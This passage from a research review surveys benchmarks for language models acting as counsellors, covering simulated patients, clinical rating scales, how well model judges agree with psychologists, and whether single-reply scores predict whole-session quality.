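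The map showed one difference that matters for the scores, a group of short, hesitant or unconvinced answers that came mostly from humans. One psychologist playing a patient answered a suggestion with "Is this all I can try?" GPT-5 Chat was more likely to write that it could probably get up and make tea, and that a small step like that felt doable. Pombal and colleagues acknowledge that the simulated patients shared very openly and consistently accepted suggestions, even though their instructions said not to agree by default. One of their psychologists found the patients "too easy to work with".

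This weakens the main advantage of a live test, which is that the model has to deal with the consequences of its replies. A patient who accepts everything makes those consequences too mild. If a model told Lena to rehearse in front of Tom, the colleague who makes fun of her, a real client would probably object or go quiet. A simulated one might say it sounds doable, and the judge would then read a conversation in which the suggestion seemed to work.

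The choice of patient model also affects the scores. When GPT-5 played the patients instead of Claude 4.5 Haiku, Gemma3 4B's score rose from 3.05 to 3.41, and GPT-5's score as clinician fell from 3.60 to 3.33. The two rankings still put 86% of model pairs in the same order.

### Sword Health's interest and newer scores

Sword Health, which built MindEval, also develops language models for mental health. It explains in *Introducing MindEval* that it built the test because it had no reliable way to measure its own models. The company makes specialised models, so it benefits when general-purpose ones score poorly, which is a reason to treat the claim that general-purpose models are unsuitable with some care. But Sword Health released the code, the instructions and the psychologists' ratings, so outsiders can check the work. The doubts above about the judge's guidelines and the patients' realism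 come from that material.

The ranking on the company's website still lists only the twelve models from 2025. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues, most of whom work at Sword Health, reported newer scores in October 2026. They trained a version of Qwen3.5-35B-A3B for counselling, and it scored 3.92 at its best point in training and 3.80 at the end.

The trained model's 3.92 and Gemini 2.5 Pro's 3.83 come from different test conditions, so the gap between them doesn't show how much better the trained model is. The new conversations had 10 turns instead of 20, and GLM 5.2 played both the patient and the judge. The judge also followed a version of the instructions that penalises long replies, under which Gemini 2.5 Pro scored only 3.21 with the original judge in 2025. Two other judges scored the new model's best point at 4.13 on the same conversations. The trained model may well be much better than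 those of 2025, but only a run under the original conditions could show by how much.

### CARE-Bench

Wang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *CARE-Bench*, tried to make simulated clients more difficult. Their test is in Chinese and has 500 client profiles, ten times as many as MindEval. They collected more than 1,500 published counselling cases, used GPT-4o to extract details such as family background, personality and current concerns, and asked two psychologists to check the profiles against the original cases. The final selection covers eight subjects, from education to marriage, and clients from young children to people over 65.

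Ten psychologists then chatted with the simulated clients, played by Qwen2.5-Max, and reported what seemed realistic or unrealistic. Wang and colleagues turned this feedback into an average of five principles for each client. Under one principle, a distrustful client stubbornly rejects suggestions at first and only later shows some helplessness. Before the client sends a message, the system rewrites the relevant principles as yes-or-no questions, checks the draft against them and revises it until it passes.

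For example, a counsellor asks a man who keeps arguing with his wife whether he has tried talking to her calmly. Without principles, the client answers that he has tried a few times but they always end up arguing, while with principles he adds that she never really listens to him.

Two psychology professionals rated both versions on 50 profiles, using a scale from 1 to 7. The principles raised the score for authenticity from 5.85 to 6.25 and the score for challenging the counsellor from 3.83 to 4.08, which was still the lowest of the six qualities rated. So even clients with expert guidance were more believable than challenging, much like MindEval's patients.

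GPT-4o scored the finished conversations on three established scales. The Working Alliance Inventory (WAI) measures Bordin's three components of the alliance. Part of the Barrett-Lennard Relationship Inventory (BLRI) measures empathy, and the Counselor Competencies Scale–Revised (CCS-R) measures skills. On a sample of 100 conversations, GPT-4o's scores had an average consistency of 0.72 with those of two psychologists.

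| Model | Alliance (WAI, 1 to 5) | Empathy (BLRI, −3 to +3) | Skills (CCS-R, 1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.96 | 2.10 | 4.39 |
| GPT-4o | 3.62 | 1.59 | 3.81 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 3.59 | 1.70 | 3.78 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.51 | 1.63 | 3.72 |
| CPsyCounX (counselling model) | 3.51 | 1.68 | 3.52 |
| MeChat (counselling model) | 3.26 | 1.44 | 3.45 |

The two models trained for counselling did not perform best overall. CPsyCounX beat GPT-4o on empathy, but both counselling models scored lowest on skills, and MeChat came last on every measure. MeChat's developers used ChatGPT to expand single questions and answers into longer conversations for training. The comparison can't show whether this caused MeChat's low scores, because the models also differ in their underlying systems and instructions.

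Wang and colleagues attribute DeepSeek-R1's lead to its reasoning before each reply, in which it looked for the distorted thought behind what the client said. MindEval gives mixed support for this. Its top four models all reason before answering, but the reasoning version of Qwen3-235B scored lower than the ordinary version (2.82 versus 3.48).

On the alliance scale, the models averaged highest on bond (3.87) and lowest on agreement on tasks (3.34). Among the skills, they did best at creating a supportive atmosphere (4.15) and worst at helping the client change (3.43), mainly because they rarely confronted clients who contradicted themselves. The two psychologists also rated these areas highest and lowest on both scales. This fits the complaint about comfort zones in MindEval, although the two tests use different languages, clients and judges.

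CARE-Bench's live test also showed that models did worse with clients who were low in openness, conscientiousness or agreeableness, or high in neuroticism (a tendency towards anxiety, anger and sadness). Psychologists who read the poorly scored conversations found that clients low in openness dismissed suggestions such as keeping a journal as useless for their actual problems. With very anxious or volatile clients, the models kept repeating advice to calm down, and the conversation stalled.

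When clients low in conscientiousness said they felt hesitant and that trying was pointless, the models pressed tasks on them before addressing that feeling, which reduced trust. The models would have received credit for those tasks on a checklist that only recorded whether the session included homework.

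## How do clinicians and model judges rate a conversation?

A rater can score every reply, give the whole session one score, choose between two sessions, or check a session for required parts. These methods can rank the same conversations differently, and trained clinicians often disagree even when they use the same method.

### Four ratings of Lena's session

The earlier example gave two versions of Lena's session, one that starts on presentations and drifts to her boss, and one that recovers from a dismissive sixth reply.

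| Rating design | Session that drifts | Session with one bad reply |
|---|---|---|
| Average score per reply (out of 5) | 4.6 | 4.2 |
| One score for the whole session (out of 5) | Perhaps 4 from a rater who values warmth, 2 from one who values progress | Perhaps 3 from the first rater, 4 from the second |
| Choice between the two | Probably wins if the question is which was more pleasant | Probably wins if the question is which helped more with presentations |
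| Checklist of five parts | 3 | 5 |

The session that drifts gets the higher average because every reply counts equally, regardless of when it comes. A score of 1 lowers the average by the same amount whether the bad reply comes first, when Lena might leave, or sixth, when the model still has time to apologise. Ranking the sessions by their lowest score would reveal the bad reply but still put the more useful session second.

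A single score for the session lets the rater decide what matters most, but the score also depends on what the rater remembers. *Human Evaluation of Conversations is an Open Problem* (Smith, Hsu and colleagues, 2022) cites psychological research showing that people give extra weight to the beginning and end of a series. Lena's session opens with a clear plan and closes with an accurate summary, so a rater could easily give too little weight to problems in the middle.

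Smith and colleagues compared several rating designs on general chatbots. Paid online workers chatted with the bots, and each side wrote six messages. Some workers rated one model at a time, by reply and again at the end, while others chose between two models. No design was best for every comparison:

- Choosing between two replies at each point worked well when one model's replies clearly fitted the conversation better.
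- Choosing between whole conversations worked well when differences appeared only after several messages, such as a habit of writing long replies.
- Rating one model at a time worked well for models that differed slightly in quality, such as two sizes of the same model.

These bots made small talk, so the results may not carry over to therapy. But drift also appears only after several messages, which is a reason to compare whole sessions. Choosing reply by reply can also hide the effects of a model's weaker replies. In Smith and colleagues' version, both models continued the conversation from the chosen reply, and the other reply was dropped.

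A preference between two systems is easy to understand, but it doesn't show whether either is good enough to use. In *Decision Support Framework for Quality Assurance and Enhancement of Therapeutic Artificial Intelligence*, Kang, Kwon and colleagues (2026) asked 15 people to try the old and new versions of a counselling chatbot based on GPT-4. Thirteen preferred the new one, and a psychologist who did not know which was which preferred it in three of four scenarios. The participants chose which version to try first, so the order may have affected their preference.

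### Three clinical scales

Unlike a checklist, a clinical scale also measures how well the therapist did each part of the session. The Cognitive Therapy Rating Scale (CTRS), which supervisors use to rate CBT sessions, has 11 items scored from 0 to 6. On the agenda item, a therapist scores 0 for setting no agenda, 2 for a vague or incomplete one, and 4 for agreeing with the patient on one that includes specific problems. A 6 also requires the therapist to set priorities, fit the agenda to the time available, and follow it.

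Lena's session would probably get a 4 for agenda, since she and the model agreed on a specific problem but did not stick to it. It would score close to 0 on the homework item, which covers CBT tasks for the coming week.

In the observer-rated short form of the Working Alliance Inventory, an observer scores 12 statements from 1 to 5, four each on goals, tasks and the bond. One goal item is "The client and counselor are working on mutually agreed upon goals." A task item is "There is agreement about the steps taken to help improve the client's situation," and a bond item is "There is a mutual liking between the client and counselor." Lena's session might score well on the liking item. The goal item is harder to score, because she agreed to a goal but then spent most of the session on something else.

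The Quality of Behavioral Activation Scale (Q-BAS) measures treatment fidelity in behavioural activation, a treatment for depression in which clients plan activities that could lift their mood. Fidelity is the degree to which a therapist delivers the required parts of a therapy as intended. The scale's 14 items include assessing mood, planning activities, and encouraging the client to observe how activities affect mood. Each item is scored from 0 to 6, and a 3 counts as satisfactory.

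### The alliance in 859 text sessions

*Understanding the Therapeutic Relationship between Counselors and Clients in Online Text-based Counseling* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2024) applies the alliance scale to real counselling. The researchers collected 859 50-minute text sessions between nine professional counsellors and 82 clients. The sessions averaged 76 messages, almost four times as many as a MindEval conversation.

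Observers can't see liking or trust directly in a transcript, so the researchers wrote guidelines describing how each score on each item appears in text. Four people tried the guidelines on 15 conversations and revised them over three rounds. Their intraclass correlation (ICC), where 1 means perfect agreement, rose from 0.53 to 0.66. Three of the four then rated 79 sessions, with ICCs of 0.76 for goals, 0.66 for tasks and 0.65 for the bond. Clinicians who had not helped write the guidelines might agree less, and the 79 sessions involved only eight clients.

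Four models also rated the sessions. GPT-4 did best when it had the detailed guidelines and had to cite evidence from the conversation. Its ratings then had a correlation of about 0.50 with the experts' scores, which corresponds to about a quarter of the variation in those scores. That level of agreement is useful for finding trends across many sessions but weak for judging one client's session. *Artificial Authority* (Genovese, Hegstrom and colleagues, 2026), a review of model judges in healthcare, reports that the guidelines raised the average correlation by about 24% and GPT-4's correlation on mutual liking by 76%.

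The experts scored the human counsellors highest on the bond. The lowest-scoring item, at 3.32, was agreement that the current activity was useful. In CARE-Bench, models also scored highest on the bond and lowest on tasks. Weak agreement on tasks may therefore be common in text counselling rather than specific to language models.

### A chatbot that finished every phase

Kuhlmeier, Hanschmann and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model–Based Behavioral Activation Chatbot for Young People With Depression*, show that a checklist and a fidelity scale can give different results. Their chatbot, based on the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, followed a written plan with seven phases, from introduction to closing. It held 48 German-language sessions with simulated users. Ten clinicians, eight of them still in training, rated the transcripts.

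The researchers found that the chatbot completed all seven phases in every session, based on markers it had been instructed to add to its own messages. These markers show that it went through the phases, but not whether it did them well.

| Q-BAS item | Mean score (0–6) |
|---|---|
| Assessing mood | 5.42 |
| Planning activities | 4.98 |
| Encouraging users to observe how activities affect mood | 3.02 |
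| Explaining positive reinforcement (how rewards encourage an activity) | 2.92 |
| Average of all 14 items | 4.03 |

Two sessions scored low on nearly everything. In one, the user kept asking general self-help questions, and in the other, the user repeatedly asked, "What if that doesn't help?" The chatbot answered each question but didn't return to the plan. It also accepted an evening nap as an activity, which would have earned credit on a checklist, but clinicians noticed that it hadn't checked whether a nap was a good idea.

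Only one clinician rated each session for the main results, so a high score may partly reflect a generous rater. When another therapist rated 18 of the sessions, the two sets of scores had an intraclass correlation of 0.55 (95% confidence interval 0.15 to 0.80). The users were also easy to work with, averaging 1.23 out of 6 for difficulty, which Kuhlmeier and colleagues acknowledge may have inflated the scores.

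### TherapyJudgeBench

Huang and colleagues built TherapyJudgeBench to check TherapyGym's model judge against clinicians. It has 116 conversations of five replies each and 993 ratings by two CBT-trained clinicians, both co-authors. Only about a fifth of the conversations have ratings from both clinicians, so the figures for their agreement are based on roughly 23 conversations.

Their agreement varied greatly from one CTRS item to another. Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, was 0.72 for pacing and 0.70 for homework. It was only 0.37 for interpersonal effectiveness and 0.23 for guided discovery, which means helping patients draw their own conclusions. Raters can probably agree more easily on whether a therapist set homework than on whether the therapist was warm enough. But alpha was only 0.46 for the agenda, which should also be easy to see.

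The best judge was Claude 3.7 Sonnet when given examples of each skill. Its scores had an average rank correlation of 0.56 with the clinicians' scores on nine items, close to the 0.58 between the two clinicians on all 11. (A rank correlation measures how similarly two raters order the conversations.) The judge's correlation with the clinicians was lowest on the agenda item, at 0.30. TherapyGym's low agenda scores are therefore less certain when they come only from the judge, though the clinicians also scored Qwen3-4B close to zero on this item.

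Huang and colleagues also ran the judge on 133 sessions by human counsellors from AnnoMI, a public collection whose creators had labelled 110 of them as high quality and 23 as low quality. The high-quality sessions averaged 0.41 out of 1, and the low-quality sessions averaged 0.13. Given one random session from each group, the judge would score the high-quality one higher about 93% of the time. However, telling good sessions from bad ones is easier than ranking two fairly good models.

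Even the high-quality sessions in AnnoMI averaged only 0.16 for agenda and 0.14 for homework. These are motivational interviewing sessions, which don't require a CBT agenda or homework, so a low score on these items can mean the counsellor was using another method.

How high a score is also depends heavily on the judge. Three models rated the same 30 conversations by an untrained Qwen3-4B. For pacing, Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave an average of 0.19, DeepSeek-R1 0.39 and o3-mini 0.88. Qwen3-4B's pacing would seem bad from Claude's scores but very good from o3-mini's.

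### How closely did MindEval's psychologists agree?

Pombal and colleagues also had their four psychologists score the 60 conversations they had commented on, in which three models each talked to the same 20 simulated patients. The researchers used two measures to compare the psychologists' scores with each other and with those of the judge, Claude 4.5 Sonnet.

Kendall's tau measures whether two raters put conversations in the same order. Take every possible pair of conversations, and let C be the number of pairs that both raters put in the same order and D the number they put in opposite orders. Leaving ties aside,

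τ = (C − D) / (C + D)

Four conversations make six pairs. If two raters order five pairs the same way and one differently, Kendall's tau (τ) is (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67. A τ of 1 means identical rankings, and 0 means that the raters agree no more often than they would by chance. The share of pairs in the same order is (1 + τ)/2.

Pairwise accuracy compares only conversations with the same patient. Suppose one psychologist ranks three models for a patient in the order GPT-5 Chat, DeepSeek-R1, Qwen3, and another ranks them GPT-5 Chat, Qwen3, DeepSeek-R1. They agree on two of the three pairs, so the accuracy for that patient is 67%. The final figure is the average over all patients, and guessing would give about 50%.

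| Psychologist | Tau with the other three | Tau with the judge | Accuracy with the other three | Accuracy with the judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.16 to 0.39 | 0.42 | 57% to 76% | 77% |
| 2 | 0.12 to 0.16 | 0.16 | 53% to 58% | 56% |
| 3 | 0.13 to 0.39 | 0.21 | 53% to 76% | 63% |
| 4 | 0.12 to 0.37 | 0.30 | 57% to 67% | 66% |

The judge's ratings matched a psychologist's about as well as another psychologist's did, so in that sense Pombal and colleagues are right to conclude that model judges can be on par with clinical psychologists. But this is a low standard, because psychologists often disagreed with each other. A tau of 0.12 means that two psychologists put about 56% of pairs in the same order, and even 0.39 means only about 70%. Pombal and colleagues call values between 0.2 and 0.4 moderate to high, following a convention from machine translation research.

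The judge's instructions also included five of the rated conversations with the psychologists' average scores, so the judge had examples of how this particular group rated.

Agreement may have been low because the psychologists were hesitating between a 3 and a 4, in which case averaging several ratings would remove much of the noise. Or they may have had different ideas of good therapy. One might think Lena needed to talk about her boss, while another might think the model should have brought her back to presentations. The average would then be a compromise that perhaps none of them held. The data can't separate these explanations. The three models may also have been too similar to rank easily.

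Agreement was especially low on the therapeutic alliance, where tau between psychologists ranged from 0.04 to 0.19. This is a problem for conversation-level scores because the alliance is one of the main things raters can't judge from a single reply. Li, Lu and colleagues' experts agreed much more closely on the alliance, although an ICC and a tau are not directly comparable. Those experts had a description for every score and three rounds of practice, which suggests that better guidelines and training could help.

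On AI-specific communication, the judge's tau with individual psychologists ranged from 0.22 to 0.53, while tau between psychologists ranged from −0.01 to 0.30. The judge may be better at applying the written criteria consistently when faults such as repetition are visible in the text.

A judge that is unreliable on one conversation can still rank models well over many. Suppose it picks the better of two models for 67% of patients, and its mistakes are independent. Over 50 patients, the number in MindEval's main test, there is about a 99% chance that most of its verdicts would favour the better model. But if the judge consistently favours something irrelevant, it will repeat the same mistake across patients, and adding more patients won't help.

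### Do judges prefer their own model, or longer replies?

GPT-5, which ranked itself first in MindEval, seems to favor its own responses. For 72% of patients, it ranked itself higher than Claude 4.5 Sonnet ranked it. This is hard to see in the full ranking because the two judges still put 91% of model pairs in the same order.

GPT-5 gave all twelve models higher scores than Claude did, and the gap was largest for OpenAI's two models. It was 0.74 points for GPT-oss-120B and 0.64 for GPT-5 itself, compared with 0.27 to 0.48 for the others. GPT-5 may score familiar writing higher, or the two models may share real strengths that it scores higher than Claude does.

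The other judges did not favour themselves in this way. Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked itself slightly lower than Claude 4.5 Sonnet ranked it. Claude ranked itself third, while GPT-5 ranked it second and Gemini ranked it first, so self-preference is unlikely to have distorted MindEval's main results much.

Model judges can also prefer text written by language models in general. Genovese and colleagues describe a GPT-4 judge that scored GPT-3.5's summaries higher than human-written ones, even when human raters preferred the human-written summaries. In therapy research, this preference would matter most when a judge compares a model with a human therapist.

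The evidence on length is more reassuring. In MindEval, models averaged more than ten sentences per reply. When Pombal and colleagues told them to keep replies short, the highest scores fell, but the lowest scores and the overall average rose. Shorter replies may also differ in content, so this doesn't isolate the effect of length.

In a stricter test with 320 sessions, Huang and colleagues found that neither padding nor jargon raised the average score from one model judge, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The score fell slightly, from 0.232 to 0.227, when they lengthened some of the therapist's messages without adding CBT terms. It also fell slightly, to 0.228, when they more than tripled the number of CBT terms per session without improving the therapy.

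Using several model judges from different companies may offset the preferences of any one judge. Genovese and colleagues report that a panel of smaller models matched human judgments better than GPT-4 alone on general questions. But single judges that reasoned step by step did better than panels at evaluating summaries of medical records.

### When can a model judge be trusted?

Badawi, Rahimi and colleagues (2026), in *When Can We Trust LLMs in Mental Health?*, studied judges on a much larger scale, though only with single replies. Their MentalBench-100k contains 10,000 one-message conversations, each with one human reply and nine from models. For 1,000 of these, three experts with psychiatric training rated all ten replies on seven qualities. GPT-4o, o4-mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash rated the same replies, producing 70,000 ratings per judge.

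The study distinguishes two kinds of reliability. Consistency measures whether the judge and the experts rank the sources of replies similarly. Absolute agreement also requires similar scores. A judge that always gives 0.8 points more than the experts would have perfect consistency but lower absolute agreement. The table shows the range across the four judges.

| Quality | Consistency (ICC) | Absolute agreement (ICC) | Judge's score minus experts' score |
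|---|---|---|---|
| Guidance | 0.85 to 0.95 | 0.48 to 0.84 | +0.25 to +0.77 |
| Informativeness | 0.86 to 0.92 | 0.68 to 0.92 | −0.14 to +0.46 |
| Empathy | 0.84 to 0.91 | 0.29 to 0.50 | +0.58 to +0.82 |
| Helpfulness | 0.73 to 0.90 | 0.39 to 0.74 | +0.43 to +0.75 |
| Understanding | 0.36 to 0.87 | 0.18 to 0.81 | +0.03 to +0.40 |
| Relevance | 0.31 to 0.73 | 0.14 to 0.74 | +0.05 to +0.43 |
| Safety | 0.26 to 0.69 | 0.12 to 0.60 | +0.12 to +0.25 |

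The model judges were most reliable on guidance and informativeness. On empathy, they ranked the models well but overrated them by up to 0.82 points on a five-point scale. Subtracting a fixed amount could correct some of this, but the confidence intervals for empathy are wide, partly because each estimate is based on only nine sources of replies. GPT-4o's consistency of 0.84, for example, has an interval from 0.33 to 0.89.

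These figures also describe averages over 1,000 conversations. A consistency of 0.9 means that a judge can rank models by their average guidance, but its score for any one reply may still be unreliable. MindEval's results for individual conversations are much weaker, and they are a better indication of how reliable a single score is.

Badawi, Rahimi and colleagues conclude that safety and relevance still need human oversight. Safety ratings are hard to compare partly because the experts gave every model an average between 4.46 and 4.96, which leaves little difference to rank. Comparing averages also can't show whether a judge catches the few dangerous replies, which matters most for safety.

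## Do single-turn gains carry over to whole conversations?

Suppose training makes a model better at answering single messages from distressed people. If those gains don't carry over to whole conversations, its single-turn score S will rise while its conversation-level score C rises much less, stays the same or falls. The model might answer Lena's message about her sleepless night even more warmly and still never give her a practice task.

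Many studies compare the same models' scores on single-turn and conversation tests, but a lower conversation score doesn't mean that gains fail to carry over. If training raises a model's single-turn score from 60 to 80 and its conversation score from 40 to 60, the whole gain has carried over, even though the model scores 20 points lower on conversations both before and after training.

Other studies compare models to see whether those with the best replies also have the best conversations. Agreement between the two is encouraging, but it may arise because newer and larger models are better at most things. It doesn't show how training an existing model on single replies will affect C. The most direct evidence would come from testing one model on both S and C before and after that training.

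### Lower scores in conversation

*Can LLMs Move Beyond Short Exchanges to Realistic Therapy Conversations?* describes *CareBench-CBT*, a test of 18 models on exam-style questions, case vignettes and longer dialogues. The models scored well on publicly available questions but worse when experts reworded them. They also had difficulty with the vignettes and were much less skilled in dialogue than human counsellors.

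The drop after rewording suggests that familiar wording had inflated the exam scores. If so, models had less skill to carry over to dialogues than their exam scores indicated, which explains part of the gap between the two.

The comparison with human counsellors gives the dialogue scores a useful reference point. But the therapists in CounselBench were only writing forum posts, so the two results together don't show that models are better than humans at single replies but worse at conversations.

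*DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026) tested 25 models on messages about suicide and self-harm. Clinicians wrote the users' messages and listed what a good reply should contain, giving more important points more weight. The models earned 74.2% of the available weight when the user sent one message and 68.5% in conversations, almost all of which had three user messages. Most models scored lower in conversations.

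Rein and colleagues don't conclude that conversation made the models worse. The conversations may have been harder cases with more demanding criteria. The models also had to build on their own earlier replies, and only this explanation concerns conversation itself.

Differences in scale can make the gap between single-reply and whole-conversation scores look much bigger. In Badawi, Laskar and colleagues' study of single replies, Qwen3-4B averaged 3.60 on a scale from 1 to 5, about 65% of the way up. In MindEval, it averaged 2.16 on a scale from 1 to 6, only 23% of the way up, but Pombal and colleagues had told the judge to expect mostly modest scores. In both studies, it ranked last among the models tested.

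Graf, Pyatkin and colleagues (2026), in *TurnWise*, avoided these problems by giving models the same request both alone and after as many as seven earlier messages on related subjects. The requests were general and unrelated to therapy. A model judge then compared each model's two answers. If the earlier messages made no difference, the answer given in conversation would win about half the time.

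It won less than half the time for nine of the ten models, including GPT-5 Chat (40.2%) and GPT-5.2 (47.6%). The exception was Qwen 3 8B, at 53.2%. So harder questions and stricter scales can't explain the whole gap, at least in general chat.

### Do the models with the best replies have the best conversations?

*CounselTraj* (Qi and Inaba, 2026) tested ten Chinese counselling models on both single replies and whole conversations. In the single-turn test, each model wrote the next counsellor reply at 1,278 points in dialogues from professional books. In the conversation test, each model talked with 100 simulated clients, exchanging up to 40 messages with each client. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash scored both tests from 1 to 5, using different criteria for each test.

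| Model | Single replies | Live conversations |
|---|---|---|
| CounselTrajLM | 3.34 | 4.70 |
| SoulChat2.0 | 3.24 | 3.82 |
| Crispers | 2.73 | 3.45 |
| Psyche-R1 | 2.64 | 2.44 |
| PsyDial-Pi4 | 2.59 | 3.37 |
| MindChat | 2.34 | 1.83 |
| MeChat | 2.21 | 2.38 |
| SoulChat | 2.09 | 1.71 |
| PsyChat | 1.80 | 2.03 |
| CPsyCounX | 1.68 | 1.23 |

The two tests put 41 of the 45 pairs of models in the same order, and the rank correlation is about 0.93. This is strong evidence that single-turn scores at least somewhat predict performance in conversations. The top three of the ten models are the same on both tests.

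The sizes of the differences match less well. Psyche-R1 and PsyDial-Pi4 are almost level on single replies but 0.93 points apart in conversation. CounselTrajLM leads SoulChat2.0 by 0.10 points on single replies but by 0.88 in conversation.

CounselTrajLM did worse than SoulChat2.0 on some reply skills. It scored 2.55 for open-ended questions, against 3.16 for SoulChat2.0, and was also behind on guided questions and on encouraging clients to explore their feelings. But in live conversations it scored 4.52 for exploration and intervention, against 3.49 for SoulChat2.0.

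Single-turn gains may not carry over because a question often improves a single reply, but a counsellor who keeps asking questions may never move the conversation forward. In a set of synthetic dialogues by the SoulChat2.0 team, 67.4% of the counsellor's messages end with a question mark. Qi and Inaba trained CounselTrajLM on 10,964 much longer dialogues. They planned these using the order of questions, reflections and suggestions in role plays by trained counsellors.

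The longer dialogues may not explain all of the gain. CounselTrajLM uses a newer underlying model, Qwen3.5-9B, and the comparison doesn't include that model without the counselling training. GPT-5.5 also wrote the training dialogues, so a judge from the same model family may have been biased toward their style.

Mandal, Arnaout and colleagues (2026), in *Graph2Counsel*, removed one of these problems by training four versions of the same model, Llama3-8B, each on a different set of synthetic counselling dialogues. GPT-4o then rated each version's answers to the 100 CounselBench questions and its live conversations with 100 simulated clients.

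| Training dialogues | Single replies (1–5) | Live conversations (0–4) |
|---|---|---|
| Graph2Counsel | 4.29 | 3.81 |
| MAGneT | 4.12 | 3.26 |
| SQPsychConv | 4.07 | 3.80 |
| CACTUS | 3.90 | 3.58 |

The same version is best on both tests, but the one trained on MAGneT drops from second place to last. It trails the best version most on authenticity (2.69 against 3.77) and conversational flow (3.39, while two other versions score a perfect 4).

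The training data probably explains this. Four therapists compared the four sets of dialogues and put MAGneT's last almost every time. They criticised the weaker dialogues for changing topic abruptly and returning to the same points, problems that a rater can't see in a single answer.

A tougher single-turn test, however, revealed a weakness in this version. It failed 60% of the CounselBench questions designed to provoke speculation about symptoms and 50% of those designed to provoke unsupported assumptions. These figures are rough because there were only 20 questions per fault, but they suggest that some mismatches arise because single-turn tests are too easy.

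The four versions differed clearly in conversation even though their exam scores were nearly equal. They answered between 61.3% and 63.1% of CounselingBench questions correctly when they didn't have to write out their reasoning. Mandal, Arnaout and colleagues compared the trained versions with each other, so these figures don't show whether the training changed the exam score.

Conversation tests also disagree with one another. CPsyCounX beat MeChat on all three scales in CARE-Bench, but in Qi and Inaba's live test MeChat scored 2.38 and CPsyCounX 1.23. So when a single-turn test and a conversation test rank two models differently, the difference may have nothing to do with the number of turns.

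### General and specialised models

*Reasoning Over Recall* (Al Kafi, Moni and Banshal, 2026) compared two general models with two trained on mental-health data. Before each reply, a search program gave the model relevant passages from a large collection of counselling conversations. The general models scored higher for empathy. Qwen2.5-3B scored 3.72 out of 5 and Phi-3-Mini scored 3.50, while the specialised models scored 3.26 and 3.24.

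The "50 turns" in the study's test were 50 separate prompts, not one long conversation. For each reply, the model's instructions contained the retrieved passages and the user's current message, but no earlier exchange. This single-turn result therefore can't show which type of model conducts a better session.

It is also weak evidence that specialised training hurts empathy. The specialised models were built on Llama 2, which is older than either general model. The judge was Qwen2.5-3B, which also ranked first. Three students also rated the replies, and Al Kafi and colleagues report that these ratings confirmed the result.

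CARE-Bench is more relevant because Wang and colleagues tested both types of model in live conversations, and neither of the two counselling models ranked first. Qi and Inaba's ten specialised models scored from 1.23 to 4.70 on the same live test, which suggests that the label "specialised" is a poor guide to performance. MindEval found that neither greater size nor reasoning before each reply guarantees a better conversation.

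### Comparisons with human sessions

In *Therapy as an NLP Task*, Iftikhar, Ransom and colleagues (2024) argued early on that researchers needed to study whole sessions. Models were already winning comparisons of single replies. In one study the paper cites, health professionals preferred a model's answers to doctors' answers on an online forum 78.6% of the time.

They started with transcripts of 27 text sessions led by peer counsellors, volunteers trained in the basics of CBT. They then recreated these sessions with a language model, giving it the clients' side of the conversation and notes on the context. Other peer counsellors had spent a year refining the model's instructions. Three licensed psychologists assessed all 54 sessions.

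The model followed CBT methods more closely than the volunteers did. But the volunteers were more empathic, according to the psychologists, and better at collaborating with clients and getting them to reflect. The volunteers also had faults, such as too much small talk.

Earlier studies had linked longer model replies to higher ratings for empathy and quality. But Iftikhar and colleagues found that, over a session, long replies let the model dominate and left clients less room to take part. Training a model to write the longer replies that raters prefer could therefore raise S and lower C.

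The study doesn't directly test whether single-turn gains carry over to whole conversations, because the evidence on single replies comes from other studies, with other models and raters. The clients in the transcripts were also talking to a human, so the recreated sessions can't show whether a model's long reply would have made a client give up.

*Assessing the Effectiveness of LLMs in Delivering Cognitive Behavioral Therapy* (Bedi, Bucur and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar comparison with professional therapists. It used 17 filmed role plays in which licensed professionals treated actors. Five small or older models read each conversation and wrote the therapist's next line. GPT-4o rated the results from 0 to 6 on six skills from the Cognitive Therapy Rating Scale. The table gives the scores of the therapists and three of the models.

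| Skill | Therapists | Mistral 7B | Qwen 7B | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding | 3.88 | 3.29 | 3.53 | 3.29 |
| Interpersonal effectiveness | 4.35 | 3.65 | 3.76 | 3.76 |
| Collaboration | 3.18 | 2.82 | 2.24 | 2.24 |
| Guided discovery | 3.41 | 3.88 | 3.88 | 3.06 |
| Focus | 3.53 | 3.06 | 2.71 | 2.47 |
| Strategy for change | 3.29 | 2.71 | 2.35 | 2.12 |

Two models beat the therapists on guided discovery, which a model can show by asking one good question. All the models fell short on focus and strategy, which depend more on the direction of the session. We would expect this pattern if skill with single replies doesn't fully carry over to whole conversations. The pattern isn't uniform, though, since Mistral's largest deficit was in interpersonal effectiveness. The two models' advantage on guided discovery is also uncertain, because Huang and colleagues' two clinicians agreed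 least on that skill.

The design may also have lowered the strategy scores. At each point, the model had to continue a session that the human therapist was leading. If it began a plan of its own, the client's next message still replied to the therapist, and the model had to start again from there.

### Before and after training

The evidence lacks a study that changes one model and measures the effect on both single-turn tasks and whole conversations. Several studies come close, but they mostly train models on conversations instead of single replies.

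Huang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B using scores for whole conversations, which raised its average rating from clinicians from 0.15 to 0.57 on a scale from 0 to 1. This result shows that suitable training can greatly improve performance in whole conversations, but it doesn't show whether single-turn performance changed.

The MAGneT dialogues come from a system described in Mandal, Chakraborty and Gurevych (2025). One model plans the session, and five others each draft a reply using a different technique, such as reflection or questioning. Another model chooses which techniques suit the moment, and a final model combines the drafts.

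They trained one version of Llama3-8B on these dialogues and another on dialogues that a single model had produced with a prompt from an earlier dataset, Psych8k. GPT-4o rated conversations from both versions on the same six CBT skills that Bedi and colleagues used. The version trained on MAGneT averaged 3.70 out of 6, and the Psych8k-style version averaged 3.28. Psychologists also preferred the MAGneT version.

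Llama3-8B, with the Psych8k prompt and no extra training, had averaged 3.48 when it produced the training dialogues. If these ratings are comparable, training on conversations helped in one case and hurt in the other. The quality of the training dialogues matters as well as their format.

MAGneT's good result seems to conflict with its last place in the Graph2Counsel study. One reason may be that the two studies compared it with different models. Mandal, Chakraborty and Gurevych found that MAGneT also beat a model trained on CACTUS-style dialogues, but they had regenerated those dialogues with Llama3-8B. The Graph2Counsel study used the original CACTUS dialogues, which GPT-4o had written, and there were about 70 times as many of them.

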